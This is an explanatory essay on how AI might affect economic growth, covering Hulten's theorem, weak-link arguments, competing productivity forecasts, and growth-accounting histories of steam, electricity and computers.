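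AI's share is now rising. In Korinek and McKelvey's estimates, spending on the use of AI models grew about 2.45-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, while the price of an answer of a given quality fell by 94% a year. If buyers were only responding to the lower price, σ would have to be about 1.3, well above almost every estimate for earlier machines. But many buyers were using AI for the first time or for something new, as firms presumably did with computers before 2000. Data on spending for established uses would help separate the two explanations. If companies spend less on AI translation each year as it gets cheaper, while total spending on AI grows, then the growth is coming from new tasks and can continue only as long as the range of tasks AI can do keeps expanding.

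## Marginal value and total contribution

A sector that has lost nearly all of its share, as farming has, may still be essential to the economy. Adam Smith described a similar puzzle in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Nothing is more useful than water, yet it can be exchanged for almost nothing, while a diamond has hardly any use but can be exchanged for a great deal. Economists resolved the puzzle in the 1870s by distinguishing the value of the last unit sold, which sets the price, from the total value of all units.

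A household might be willing to pay $100 for its first bucket of water each day, which it drinks. It would pay $20 for a second bucket to cook with, $5 for a third to wash with, $1 for a fourth to do laundry, and 10 cents for a fifth to water the garden. If water costs 10 cents a bucket, the household buys all five and spends 50 cents. The water is worth $126.10 to the household, so its consumer surplus, the value of the water minus what it paid, is $125.60 a day. Someone who buys a diamond for $3,000 and would have paid $3,100 gets a one-time surplus of $100.

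Only the 50 cents counts toward the water company's share of GDP:

share = (value of the last unit × number of units) / GDP

If a drought leaves every household with one bucket of water a day, the price rises above $20, because at any lower price they would all try to buy a second bucket. Households then spend at least 40 times as much on water as before, although they have lost four fifths of it. The shortage reduces the sector's total contribution and, by raising the price so much, increases its share.

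The LessWrong commenter robo applies this to technology in a reply to ParrotRobot (2025) in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*. If someone in 1800 asked what shares of the 2025 economy go to farm machinery and to top hats, both answers would be tiny. Judging by those shares, neither would seem to matter much to humanity.

### Hulten's theorem

Although prices say little about total contribution, they are a good guide to the value of a small improvement. In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten proved that a small productivity gain in one industry raises total output by

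gain in GDP ≈ (industry's sales / GDP) × productivity gain

For example, if trucking companies sell $500 billion of services in a $10 trillion economy and find a way to carry the same freight with 1% less labor, fuel and equipment, they save $5 billion. In a competitive economy, inputs that cost $5 billion produce about $5 billion of output elsewhere, so GDP rises by 0.05%, which is trucking sales as a share of GDP (5%) times the reduction in inputs (1%).

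Cheaper trucking will also lead people to use more of it, but the extra use adds almost nothing at first. Before the improvement, the last dollar of resources produced the same value in trucking as everywhere else, so moving a few dollars between uses makes no difference. The formula therefore omits the elasticity of substitution (σ) and any information about which industries supply which.

The formula uses sales, whereas a sector share uses value added. If a mill with no purchased inputs sells $40 of flour to a bakery that sells $100 of bread, GDP is $100, and the two businesses' sales equal 40% and 100% of GDP. When both become 1% more productive, GDP rises by 1.4%, because flour becomes cheaper and the bakery also gets more bread out of it. Weighting the two gains by value added would give only 1%. The difference matters for AI because AI companies sell much of their output to other businesses.

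Hulten's theorem requires an efficient economy, in which prices equal the cost of producing one more unit, and it is exact only for very small changes. Forecasts of AI's effects rely on both conditions.

### One formula, two forecasts

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the theorem to tasks instead of industries. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is then the affected tasks' share of GDP times the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates a gain of about 0.66% over ten years, the lowest of the forecasts listed earlier.

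Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and got a gain about ten times as large:

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 19.9% | 60% |
| Part of those tasks for which AI is profitable | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs on those tasks | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.7% | 6.8% |
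| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The estimates differ by a factor of three in the share of tasks that AI can affect. Acemoglu's 19.9% comes from a study of whether AI could greatly reduce the time that particular tasks take. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and it is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume is close to the share of GDP. Estimates depend heavily on how exposure to AI is defined. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, and finds that 42% of jobs are exposed.

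Acemoglu's 23% is the weakest of his inputs. It comes from a study of when computer vision would be cheaper than workers at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will not get cheaper. The same study's projections put the figure at about 50% in ten years if costs fell by 22% a year, and about 80% if they fell by half each year. The central estimates of AI price declines given earlier are all larger than 22% a year, which favors Aghion and Bunel's 50%. However, both forecasts rely on the computer vision study, which may be a poor guide to language models.

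Aghion and Bunel get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by using the lowest and highest values they found for each input. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth*, which models how industries buy from one another, has main estimates of 0.25 to 0.6 points. Differences in σ explain none of this disagreement. With Acemoglu's inputs, an exact calculation gives a ten-year gain of 0.74% if σ is 0.5 and 0.83% if σ is 2, assuming the resources saved move to other tasks. The changes he considers are small enough for the theorem to work well.

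Aghion and Bunel mention two effects the formula leaves out. AI may help researchers produce ideas, which would raise growth for longer, and a few large companies may dominate the supply of data and computing power, which would lower growth.

### Why large changes are different

ParrotRobot sums up the logic of the theorem by writing that if a sector is 11% of GDP, the economy is "11% bottlenecked" on it. This is a fair description of a small change and a poor one of a large change. The two-sector economy from the previous section makes the difference clear. If a sector starts with a share s of spending and its output changes by a factor of x while the rest of the economy's output stays fixed, GDP changes by the factor

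[s × x^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − s)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

For a sector with 2% of spending, this gives:

| Output of the small sector | GDP if σ = 0.5 | GDP if σ = 1 | GDP if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more | +0.02% | +0.02% | +0.02% |
| Twice as much | +1.0% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| 100 times as much | +2% | +10% | +39% |
| A tenth as much | −15% | −4.5% | −2.7% |
| None | −100% | −100% | −4% |

In the first row σ makes no difference, as Hulten's theorem implies. In the last row the economy either stops or loses 4% of its output, depending on σ, even though the sector had a 2% share in both cases. Shoppers who lose one supermarket chain go to another, but a factory that loses its electricity shuts down, even if the chain and the power company had the same sales.

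A large change is a series of small ones, and the theorem holds for each of them if the share is updated at every step. If σ is 1, the share stays at 2% and the steps add up to 10%. If σ is 0.5, the share shrinks as the sector's output grows, so each step adds less than the last. If the sector's output falls instead, the share rises and each step subtracts more than the last.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem by including this change in the share. For the two-sector economy, their approach amounts to adding a second term:

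change in ln(GDP) ≈ sΔ + ½ × s(1 − s) × ((σ − 1)/σ) × Δ²

where Δ is the change in the natural logarithm of the sector's output. The first term is Hulten's. The second corrects for the fact that the share moves along the way, and it disappears if σ is 1. Because it contains Δ squared, it hardly matters for a small change but grows quickly for larger ones. If σ is 0.5, it is negative whether output rises or falls, so it makes gains smaller and losses bigger.

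| Output of the small sector, σ = 0.5 | Hulten's term alone | With the second term | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | +1.4% | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| Halves | −1.4% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Falls to a tenth | −4.5% | −9.3% | −15% |

The correction works well when output doubles or halves, but it misses more than a third of the loss when output falls to a tenth. In a real economy, the second term also depends on how industries supply one another and how easily workers can move between them. Baqaee and Farhi derive the term for such networks.

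Oil is their main example of a small sector with a large effect. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) points out that rapid increases in the price of oil came before almost all US recessions, and that they seem to matter far more than the size of the oil sector would allow. Baqaee and Farhi find that the extra terms almost triple the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. (A 2017 version of the paper had put the effect at 0.7% of world GDP without them and 2.4% with them.)

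The same terms reduce growth over long periods, because industries with slow productivity growth gain sales share. This is how the Baumol effect appears in Hulten's formula. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it reduced US TFP growth by a total of 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

The difference between gains and losses also matters for AI risk. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since damage to one link can do great harm to the whole economy. In the example above, an AI system that doubled the output of a small essential sector would raise GDP by 1%, but a hacker who used the same system to shut that sector down could halt the rest of the economy.

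### Infinite software

Jones uses the same economy to ask what would happen if software became unlimited. The derivation takes two steps. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative, so x^((σ − 1)/σ) shrinks to zero as x grows without limit. Only the (1 − s) is left inside the brackets, and GDP rises by the factor

(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s). Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. A hundredfold increase in software would produce nearly all of that gain.

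In his May 2026 slides, Jones concludes that infinite software would make us "just 2% richer" and states the general rule that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share. The rule holds only if σ is close to 0.5. For a small share s, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ). For software, that is 0.9% if σ is 0.3 and 6% if σ is 0.75. As σ approaches 1, the gain grows without limit.

The 2% share is also probably too low for this purpose. Jones and Tonetti support it with the share of GDP produced by the publishing industries, which include software companies. In such figures, programmers who write software for a bank's own use are part of the financial sector. If all software work came to 5% of GDP, the gain at a σ of 0.5 would be 5.3%.

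Jones has also calculated how much automating all cognitive labor would raise GDP, and the result has been reported as both 50% and 19%. Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026, *Past Automation and Future AI*, assume that cognitive labor receives a third of GDP and that σ is 0.5, so GDP is multiplied by 1/(1 − 1/3), a 50% increase. Their March paper keeps the share at a third but lowers σ to 0.3, which gives 19% (the paper rounds it down to 18%). According to Conversable Economist, Jones's published essay also gives 19%, but with cognitive labor at 50% of all inputs. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports from Jones and Tonetti's paper. The difference therefore comes from the choice of σ, and Jones and Tonetti say the result is sensitive to it.

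All these figures share a more important assumption, that the output of every other task stays the same. But if AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could do something else. If they were as productive in their new jobs as in their old ones, the output of the remaining tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the total gain would be

(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| What becomes unlimited | Share (s) | σ | Gain if other tasks stay the same | Gain if the freed workers and machines move to them |
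|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5 | 2% | 4% |
| Cognitive labor | 1/3 | 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| Cognitive labor | 1/3 | 0.3 | 19% | 78% |
| Cognitive labor | 1/2 | 0.2 | 19% | 138% |

The last column is too optimistic, since an accountant will not quickly become a good electrician. But the column before it is too pessimistic, because it assumes that none of these people ever does other useful work. The choice of column makes little absolute difference for software, but for cognitive labor it can matter more than σ does. A reader who sees only the 19% might wrongly conclude that even this much automation could not double GDP.

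Bayesian Investor accepts the logic of weak links but objects to a different part of the calculation, expecting robots to do general labor as well as a typical person by around 2030, at least for the tasks that growth requires. The share s would then approach 100%, and GDP in the formula would rise without limit at any σ. Energy or other physical inputs would become the weak links. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecast relies mainly on a guess that AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones.

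People who use shares to define advanced AI also have to choose between the share before automation and the share after it. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". ParrotRobot would measure this after the economy has adjusted, so AI would have to earn more than half of GDP. Robo would use the value of the work today, because AI that did all remote work almost for free might earn very little while human manual labor remained valuable. ParrotRobot replies that ordinary software could gradually take over half of today's tasks in 50 years, and nobody would say that general intelligence had arrived.

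In the formula for infinite software, the gain depends on the share before the change. The share afterward determines how much a further improvement would add, which is close to nothing when σ is below 1.

### The cost of doing without railroads

Economic historians estimate a technology's total contribution by asking what people would have done without it. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel calculated the "social saving" of US railroads in 1890, meaning the extra cost of moving the same goods by the next best method. If a shipper pays $50 million to send grain by rail and would have paid $80 million to send it by canal and wagon, the social saving is $30 million. The social saving can be larger or smaller than the railroad's revenue, depending on how much the alternative would have cost.

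Boats were often cheaper than trains per mile, so Fogel had to add their less obvious costs. Cargo was more likely to get lost or damaged on the water, wagons had to carry goods to and from the docks, and merchants needed larger stocks because boats were slow and canals froze in winter. Even so, the social saving on farm products came to just under 3% of gross national product (GNP), after allowing for some canals and roads that Americans could have built instead of railroads. Fogel concluded that railroads were not indispensable to American growth, contrary to what many historians had thought.

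Fogel's method overstates the saving because it assumes that people would have shipped the same goods over the same distances at the higher price, when they would have shipped less. But it also understates the benefit by leaving out much of what cheap transport made possible, such as factories that could sell to the whole country.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth: A "Market Access" Approach*, therefore used the value of farmland. They calculated the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties and measured how much land prices rose in counties that gained better access to markets between 1870 and 1890. They estimated that removing all railroads in 1890 would have cut the value of US farmland by about 60%. Converted into annual income, the loss is a little over 3% of GNP, only slightly more than Fogel's figure. They disagreed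 with him more about the alternatives, estimating that new canals would have made up for only a small part of the loss.

The two studies agree on the size of the effect on farming, but farming is only part of the total. Hornbeck later studied manufacturing with Martin Rotemberg, and they estimated that US productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railroads. Their figure is so much higher because they don't assume that the economy was efficient. If a factory is too small, so that an extra dollar of inputs would produce more than a dollar of output, then a railroad that helps it expand creates a gain on top of the savings on freight. Hulten's theorem and Fogel's method both leave out this gain. If firms today are similarly held back, estimates of AI's effect that count only cost savings could be far too low.

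### What people would want in return for giving it up

Economists can estimate the value of services that people use directly by asking the users. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers (2019) offered people a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for money. By varying the amount, they found the price at which half of the people would give the service up. The median price for a year without the service was $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. Most users pay nothing for these services, so their spending reveals almost none of this value. Most of the choices were hypothetical, but in the Facebook experiments, some randomly chosen participants had to give up the service to get the money.

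Brynjolfsson and Collis, working with Eggers, Erwin Diewert and Kevin Fox, used this method to propose a supplement to GDP called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods to ordinary output. Including Facebook would have raised measured US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year. That is a lot for one free product, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity growth.

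In August 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson published an estimate for AI in the *Wall Street Journal*. Users of generative AI wanted about $98 on average to go without it for a month. With about 82 million US adults using it, this comes to

82 million × $98 × 12 = about $97 billion a year

for 2024. The main AI companies had earned only about $7 billion from these tools in the United States that year. The surplus was equal to about 0.3% of GDP.

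Such estimates are rough. People usually ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and few households could afford $17,530 a year for a search engine. Values for different services also cannot be added together. Someone who loses either AI or a search engine can use the other, but losing both would be much worse. The $97 billion also covers only what users gain personally. If a company uses AI to make cheaper shoes, people benefit through lower shoe prices, which ordinary GDP should already record.

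### Why a large contribution need not mean fast growth

Growth depends on how much a contribution changes, and a very large contribution may not change at all. In the example at the start of this section, water is worth $126.10 a day to the household, but a sixth bucket would be worth less than 10 cents. A water company that supplies the same five buckets a day, year after year, adds nothing to growth, however much people would miss it.

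The surplus from AI works the same way. If it rose from almost nothing at the end of 2022 to $97 billion in 2024, it added about 0.16 percentage points a year to GDP-B growth over those two years. If it then stayed at $97 billion, people would still enjoy all of it, but it would add nothing more to growth.

Unlike shares, the sectors' total contributions also don't add up to 100% of GDP. If σ is 0.5, removing either the small sector or the large one ends production, so each has a total contribution of 100% of GDP. An economist who learned that AI had become essential in this sense would know how much GDP a shutdown would eliminate, but not whether the economy would grow by 1% or 20% the following year.

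Even a very large gain may come only once. If automating all cognitive labor raised GDP by 50% over ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and none afterward, unless AI also sped up research or further automation. Jones and Tonetti consider a more extreme case in which machines become infinitely good at 95% of all tasks and can never do the other 5%. If σ is 0.3 and the output of that 5% doesn't change, GDP rises to 3.6 times its old level. After that, output per person grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks.

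## Growth and sector shares after steam, electricity and computers

Steam engines, electricity and computers each spread through most of the economy, kept improving and led people to invent other things. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, and Chad Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly the newest. Decades of data on the earlier ones show how growth and sector shares moved.

Much of the evidence comes from growth accounting. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, adapted a formula that other economists had developed for computers. It estimates what a technology adds to the growth of labor productivity:

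contribution = (the technology's share of income × growth of its capital per worker) + (its share of output × growth of TFP in producing it)

The first part is the gain from giving workers more of the equipment. The second is the gain from using fewer resources to produce the equipment or the service it provides. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, the profits of British railways were 2.1% of GDP, and railway capital per worker grew by 5.9% a year. Railways produced 4% of output, and their TFP grew by 3.5% a year. Their contribution was therefore 2.1% × 5.9% + 4% × 3.5%, or 0.26 percentage points a year.

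Growth would not necessarily have been 0.26 points slower without railways, since investors would have put some of the money into something else. The formula also leaves out benefits that railways were not paid for.

### Steam in Britain

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830.

| Year | Steam power (horsepower) | Water power (horsepower) | Steam's part of all power, including wind |
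|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | 6% |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | 90% |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | 98% |

Steam spread slowly because it was expensive. One horsepower cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. The cost then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, as engineers learned to build engines and boilers that could withstand high pressure. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that had previously taken 30 pounds, and high-pressure engines needed 5 pounds by the mid-nineteenth century. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services hardly used any.

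Crafts combines stationary engines with railways, which also ran on steam:

| Period | Share of GDP going to owners of steam engines and railways | Contribution of engines (points a year) | Contribution of railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.1% | 0.01 | | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.4% | 0.02 | | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 1.1% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 3.3% | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
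| 1870–1910 | 4.9% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed very little to the first acceleration in British growth. Total factor productivity growth rose from zero in 1760–1780 to 0.3% a year in 1780–1831 and 0.75% in 1831–1873. Crafts's figures imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831 and by 1.2% between 1831 and 1873. Steam accounted for about a twentieth of the growth in output per worker before 1830, and for about a third when its contribution peaked, 80 to 100 years after Watt's patent.

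Historians used to see a much sharper acceleration. A 1981 estimate put British TFP growth at 0.2% a year before 1800 and 1.3% a year in 1800–1830. By that estimate, growth took off when steam, according to Crafts, was adding 0.02 percentage points.

After 1870, steam's share of income kept rising while its contribution to growth fell by almost half. Britain had built most of its main railway lines, so railway capital per worker grew by only 0.4% a year. The large share meant that the owners of steam capital were earning a lot, but not that steam was still adding much to growth.

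Crafts may understate steam's effect after 1850, because his formula omits the gains that came when better engines helped factories grow larger and move closer together. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate for American railroads is much higher, at a quarter of US productivity in 1890, or almost 0.5 percentage points a year if spread over 60 years. Crafts has better grounds for omitting these gains for the period before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already allowed cities such as Birmingham and Manchester to grow.

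### Electricity in the United States

Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879 and opened a large power station in New York in 1882. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the start of the electrical era to 1894, when electricity supplied 1% of the power used in the median manufacturing industry. They end it around 1929, when adoption leveled off. By then, nearly 70% of homes had electricity, and electricity supplied a slightly smaller share of the median industry's power.

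US productivity growth was rapid around 1870, when steam was at its height, but it slowed as electricity arrived in the 1890s. According to Jovanovic and Rousseau, it began to rise only after 1915, as power grids spread and factories gave machines their own electric motors. The FRBSF Economic Letter (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, dates the transformation of factories by these motors to the 1920s. Annual productivity figures are so erratic that the timing of the slowdown and recovery is uncertain. Jovanovic and Rousseau elsewhere describe productivity as high early in the electrical era and falling later.

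The boom was large by historical standards but not explosive. Syverson writes that general-purpose technologies have raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, to more than 2.5% a year. If electricity fits that description, growth before the boom was roughly 1% to 1.5%. For comparison, US labor productivity grew by an average of 2¼% a year between 1889 and 2012, according to Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*

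Electricity may not fully explain the American boom. Ristuccia and Solomou (2014), in *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity boost from the spread of electric power. If electricity alone had caused the boom, the other countries should have had one too.

Electricity's share of factory power measures how widely factories used electricity. It is not a share of GDP, and it is a poor guide to how much anyone earned from electricity. When a cotton mill replaced its steam engine with an electric motor, all its power became electric, but its value added still counted as textiles.

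Jovanovic and Rousseau compare the electrical era with the era of information technology (IT), which they date from Intel's first microprocessor in 1971:

| | Electricity | IT |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption by businesses stopped accelerating | About 1905 | About 1997 |
| Spread across industries | Fast and fairly even | Uneven: a few industries invested heavily by 1975, others only after 1985 |
| Price relative to consumer prices | Fell by a factor of 10 during the 20th century | Fell by a factor of 10,000 between 1960 and about 2000 |
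| Productivity growth early in the era | Slower than before | Slower than before, by a wider margin |

The price of electricity fell by about 2% a year, and the price of computing by about 20%. (The electricity figure understates progress because it leaves out improvements in motors.) Yet the two booms were similar in size. Electricity spread quickly to nearly every industry, which made up for much of its slower improvement.

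### Computers in the United States

Large computers were already in use in the 1950s, and one predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election. But in 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The current figures for labor productivity in US business, excluding farms, show why:

| Period | Growth of labor productivity (per year) |
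|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | about 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |

The last two rows come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which also gives an average of 2.2% for the whole period since 1947. The 2.8% in the first row follows from that average and the later rates.

TFP followed a similar path. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts its growth at 0.9% a year in 1990–2000, 1.3% in 2000–2007, 0.6% in 2007–2019 and 1.0% in 2019–2025. The acceleration looks milder here because the agency divides the data by business cycles, which puts the slow early 1990s and the fast late 1990s in one period.

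### Why a fast-growing technology can take so long to matter

Simple arithmetic explains part of the delay. A technology that makes up 0.5% of output and grows by 30% a year adds 0.5% × 30%, or 0.15 percentage points, to total growth. If it keeps growing at 30%, it adds more only as its share rises. Suppose its share rises by a tenth each year:

| Year | Share of output | Points added to total growth |
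|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 0.4 |
| 20 | 3.4% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 8.7% | 2.6 |

The technology takes two decades to add a percentage point to economic growth, although it grows just as fast at the start as at the end. If falling prices held its share at 0.5%, it would still add only 0.15 points in year 30.

British railways followed a similar pattern. Between 1830 and 1850, railway capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year, but railway profits were only 0.6% of GDP, so this added 0.14 percentage points. Over the next two decades, capital per worker grew about a quarter as fast but still added 0.12 percentage points, because profits' share of GDP had more than tripled.

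Computers were also too small a part of the capital stock in 1987 to contribute much to growth, as Oliner and Sichel pointed out in 1994. They later estimated with Byrne that computer hardware earned about 1% of business income in 1974–1995 and added 0.18 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In 1995–2004 it earned 1.5% and added 0.38 points a year. The higher share accounts for about half of the increase in its contribution, and faster growth in hardware per hour worked accounts for the rest.

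### How much IT contributed

Byrne and colleagues also include software, communications equipment and the semiconductors inside the machines:

| | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of labor productivity | 1.56% | 3.06% | 1.56% |
| Contribution from using IT (points) | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Contribution from producing IT more efficiently | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Total contribution of IT | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.64 |
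| Contribution of everything else | 0.79 | 1.56 | 0.92 |
| IT capital's share of income | 3.3% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Share of output from producing hardware, software and communications equipment | 3.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% |

By these estimates, IT accounted for half of productivity growth in 1974–1995, and growth was slow because the rest of the economy contributed so little. Solow's remark was right about total growth, but slow growth did not mean that computers had no effect.

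IT directly accounts for only about half of the acceleration after 1995. Most of the other half came from TFP in businesses that did not produce IT, whose contribution rose from 0.13 points to 0.90 and then fell to 0.06. Some of those gains may have come from companies that had learned to use computers well, but others may have been unrelated to computers, and the method cannot separate the two.

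In an earlier calculation by Oliner and Sichel, which Crafts reproduces, IT's contribution rose by 0.92 percentage points between 1991–1995 and 1996–2001, slightly more than the whole 0.89-point rise in productivity growth. The later study covers more years on both sides of 1995 and uses revised data, so its estimate of half is probably better for the whole boom. But the difference shows how much IT's estimated share can depend on the years compared.

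IT capital earned its largest share of income in 2004–2012, when IT contributed least to growth. The increase after 2004 came entirely from software, while the shares of hardware and communications equipment fell. Series that define IT or total income differently can show a decline; the one Jones and Tonetti use falls after 2000. American businesses kept using computers, but the share of output from making computer hardware, communications equipment and semiconductors fell by more than 70% from its 2000 peak, partly because manufacturing moved abroad.

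### What people could see at the time

The current figures also make the past look clearer than it did. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compares successive estimates of average productivity growth between 1989 and 1995:

| Date of the estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| September 1996 | 0.89% |
| February 2000 | 1.40% |
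| June 2026 | 1.51% |

Most of the increase came by 2000, after statisticians had begun to count software as investment and made other changes. The total revision of 0.62 points is four times what the technology in the example above adds to growth in its first year. In 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, argued that the official data did not yet show the gains from IT. He was right, but people who trusted the data had good reason to doubt him.

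Predictions based on history have been less accurate. Jovanovic and Rousseau expected faster growth in the first half of the 21st century than in the 1950s and 1960s, because electricity's big gains had also come late. US labor productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 2000, compared with 2.8% in 1947–1973. In *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on a paper by Byrne and colleagues, Syverson more cautiously points out that productivity growth slowed partway through the electrical era, much as it did after 2004, and then accelerated again. The rise in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.2% after 2019 fits that pattern, but one earlier example is weak evidence that the pattern will repeat.

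### The three records compared

| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (United States) | IT (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key invention | Watt's engine, 1769 | Edison's light bulb, 1879 | Microprocessor, 1971 |
| Spread | As much power as water by 1830 | Nearly 70% of homes by 1929 | Some industries invested little until after 1985 |
| Labor productivity growth before the boom | 0.4% (1780–1831) | roughly 1% to 1.5% | 1.5% (1973–1995) |
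| Growth during the boom | 1.2% (1831–1873) | above 2.5% for about a decade | 3% (1995–2004) |
| Technology's share of income before the boom | 0.4% | not comparable | 3.3% |
| Share during the boom | 3.3% (1850–1870) | not comparable | 5.9% |
| Share afterward | 4.9% | not comparable | 6.4% |
| Largest contribution to growth (points a year) | 0.38 | 1 to 1.5 if it caused the whole boom | 1.5 |
| Years from invention to the strongest effect | 80 to 100 | about 35 to 50 | about 25 to 35 |

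In the computer era, IT capital's share of income rose before productivity growth picked up. In the data that Crafts reproduces, the share rose from 3.3% in 1974–1990 to 5.3% in 1991–1995, while productivity growth only edged up from 1.4% to 1.5%. The large increase in growth came after 1995. In the electrical era, factories had been adopting electric power for about 20 years before productivity accelerated, although this was a change in the use of electricity, not in a share of income.

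Steam's share also rose before 1830, but only from 0.1% to 0.4% of GDP. British growth had already picked up for other reasons, so whether growth or steam's share rose first is weak evidence about steam. Between 1830 and 1870, steam's share and its contribution to growth rose together.

For computers, a small but rising share of GDP would therefore have been an earlier sign than faster growth, and for electricity the earlier sign would have been adoption. But economists already know that steam, electricity and computers succeeded. Other technologies may have reached half a percent of GDP and stalled, and someone watching shares at the time could not have told which ones would stall.

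The lag appears to have shortened with each technology. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, also finds a substantial lag for steam and electricity. But its length depends on which invention is taken as the starting point. Counting from the computers of 1952 instead of the microprocessor adds almost two decades to the lag for IT.

These changes were all small compared with the forecasts for transformative AI. IT capital's share of income rose by about three percentage points, and steam's by less than five over more than a century. Labor productivity growth rose by less than one percentage point in Britain and, after 1995, by about 1.5 points in the United States. Total British GDP growth, which also reflects a growing workforce, rose from 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to 2.4% in 1831–1873. This fourfold increase during the Industrial Revolution would not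 have met a test that required growth to rise tenfold.

Small differences in yearly growth add up over decades. Steam raised British output per worker by about 23% in total between 1760 and 1910, while IT raised US output per hour by about 42% between 1974 and 2012. Part of the gap exists because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts roughly estimates adds nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to IT's contribution. Without that adjustment, IT's total would be about 30%, still more than steam's and in about a quarter of the time.

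Over longer periods, the growth rate has risen. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, cite estimates that American income per person grew by 0.7% a year between 1700 and 1820, 1.3% between 1820 and 1870, and 2.0% between 1870 and 1970. Conversable Economist suggests that the US economy may have needed all the inventions of the past 150 years just to keep growing at about 2%. If so, steady growth does not show that any one of them was unimportant. In Arab News' *A world of abundance?*, the economist Diane Coyle argues that it would be absurd to deny that steam and electricity were transformative just because the measured income gains were modest.

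## Why productivity growth slowed, and what that implies for AI

US labor productivity growth fell by about half after 1973 and again after 2004, although computers kept improving. Economists disagree about why, and each explanation implies something different for AI. If businesses needed decades to reorganize around computers, AI's gains may also come late. If statisticians missed part of what the economy produced, they may miss AI's gains too. Growth may also have slowed for reasons that had little to do with computers.

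### Factories designed for steam

*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) recounts the economic historian Paul David's 1990 comparison of the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. Around 1900, some 20 years after Edison's light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery. Neither figure reached 50% until the 1920s. The microprocessor was also about 20 years old when David was writing, so he had reason to think it was too early to give up on computers.

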